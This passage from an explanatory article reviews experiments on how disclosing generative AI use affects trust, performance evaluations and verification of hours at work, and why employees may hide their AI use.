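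Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to reduced legitimacy, meaning that people's conduct seems less proper for their role. Someone who reads that a supervisor used AI to write a performance review may think the supervisor should have written it personally, even if the review is accurate. In three of the experiments, disclosing AI use made people's conduct seem less legitimate, which partly explained the fall in trust. Algorithm aversion alone did not account for it.

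Changing the wording of the disclosure did not remove the loss. The loss also occurred whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so an employee can't avoid it by explaining that company rules require the statement. Evaluators who liked technology or thought AI was accurate still penalised disclosure, but less than others did. The loss was larger when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the user disclosed it.

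Other professionals may react similarly. Almog cites an experiment by Haiyang Yang and colleagues in which physicians read descriptions of other physicians and judged those who relied on generative AI to have weaker clinical skills.

### Checking employees' hours

A study in the December 2026 issue of *The Leadership Quarterly* measured supervisors' behavior as well as their opinions. HealthDay (2026) reports that participants acted as supervisors of employees hired to write social media posts, and learned whether each employee had used AI. They could accept the employee's own report of how long the work took or ask for verification. They trusted 68% of the employees who had done the work themselves, but only 24% of those who had used AI.

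Part of this gap may come from the question asked. AI can make a post much faster to write, so a supervisor has less idea how long the work should have taken and more reason to check the hours. A supervisor could ask for verification without thinking that AI users are generally dishonest. But the study's other experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond checking hours, because lower trust was associated with worse performance evaluations, a lower opinion of the employee's contribution and less support for promotion. Supervisors still viewed AI use more favourably than copying from another employee.

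When the organisation explicitly encouraged employees to use AI, the loss of trust was much smaller, although some of it remained. This fits Schilke and Reimann's account, because an employee who does what the company asks has a better claim to be acting properly. When the organisation had no policy, the loss was about as large as under a ban, so a firm can penalise AI use without intending to. The researchers note that most companies still had no dedicated AI policy in late 2025.

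Participants in these experiments supervised strangers on a single task. A manager who has worked with someone for years has other evidence of their honesty and skill, so one disclosure might matter less. Almog's reassurance, a short message about a candidate's record, had no effect. That is a reason for caution about this idea, but such a message is a poor substitute for knowing the candidate.

### Consulting managers who preferred the AI-assisted work

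Disclosure had a better effect in an experiment with practising managers (Yang, Allen and colleagues, 2024, *GPT in the Loop*). In June 2023, 45 mid-level managers from a large consulting firm attended a training session on generative AI and evaluated research briefs of the kind their junior analysts prepare when the firm bids for a project. Two master's students had written each brief without AI and then revised it with ChatGPT 3.5, so there were two versions of each to compare.

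The researchers randomly assigned the managers to two classrooms and told only those in one room which version had been produced with ChatGPT. Managers who weren't told could not distinguish the versions. Disclosing the use of ChatGPT led managers to rate the content more favourably and made them more willing to let junior analysts use it. They also expected analysts who used it to work faster.

This result is compatible with the loss of trust in the other experiments, because the managers rated a document, not its author. A manager can admire a brief and still think less of the analyst who needed ChatGPT to write it. These managers had also signed up for a course on the benefits of generative AI, so they were probably more favourable to it than most. With only 45 people in two rooms, any other difference between the rooms, such as an instructor's remark, could have affected the ratings.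 ChatGPT was new to offices in 2023, and managers may now be less impressed to learn that someone used it.

The managers strongly preferred junior analysts to disclose their use of ChatGPT, but were hesitant to disclose their own.

### The incentive to conceal

An employee who has used AI can disclose it and lose some trust, or hide it and risk losing more if someone finds out. Suppose disclosure lowers trust by 10 points on a 100-point scale and exposure lowers it by 20. The employee then loses less trust on average by hiding it if the chance of exposure is below 50%. If a policy that encourages AI reduces the loss from disclosure to 4 points and the loss from exposure stays at 20, the employee does better to disclose once the chance of exposure exceeds 20%.

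Managers who see only the finished work may rarely detect AI use, since the consulting managers could not identify the AI-assisted briefs. Software logs would make detection more likely, but many employees can use a chatbot on their own phone. An employer that requires disclosure but cannot check it may therefore penalise mainly the employees who obey.

People seem to want to hide their use of AI. When Almog asked workers in the visible groups whether they wanted their public feedback to include information about their reliance on AI, about 30% asked to have it removed. Ling and colleagues, whom Almog cites, found that people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey, where little was at stake.

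Concealing AI use affects the decisions of whoever receives the work. If an analyst submits a chatbot's recommendation under their own name, the manager lacks even the lowest level of transparency, a label showing the source. The manager may assume that the analyst checked facts that nobody checked. If two analysts secretly ask the same chatbot and submit the same answer, the manager will probably treat it as agreement between two independent people.

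When a policy encourages AI use, employees have less to lose by being honest about using it. Managers might strengthen this effect by disclosing their own use, although none of these experiments tested that. The Leadership Quarterly researchers also recommend training managers not to penalise AI use. This could be hard, because the workers in Almog's study penalised others for relying on AI soon after being judged for it themselves.

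An employer could instead keep detailed records of AI use but leave them out of individual appraisals, and judge staff on the quality of their decisions. In Almog's experiment, workers were more accurate when the evaluator saw only their accuracy. But a supervisor who never sees how individuals use the system cannot identify someone who accepts every recommendation unread, at least until enough of those decisions have gone wrong.
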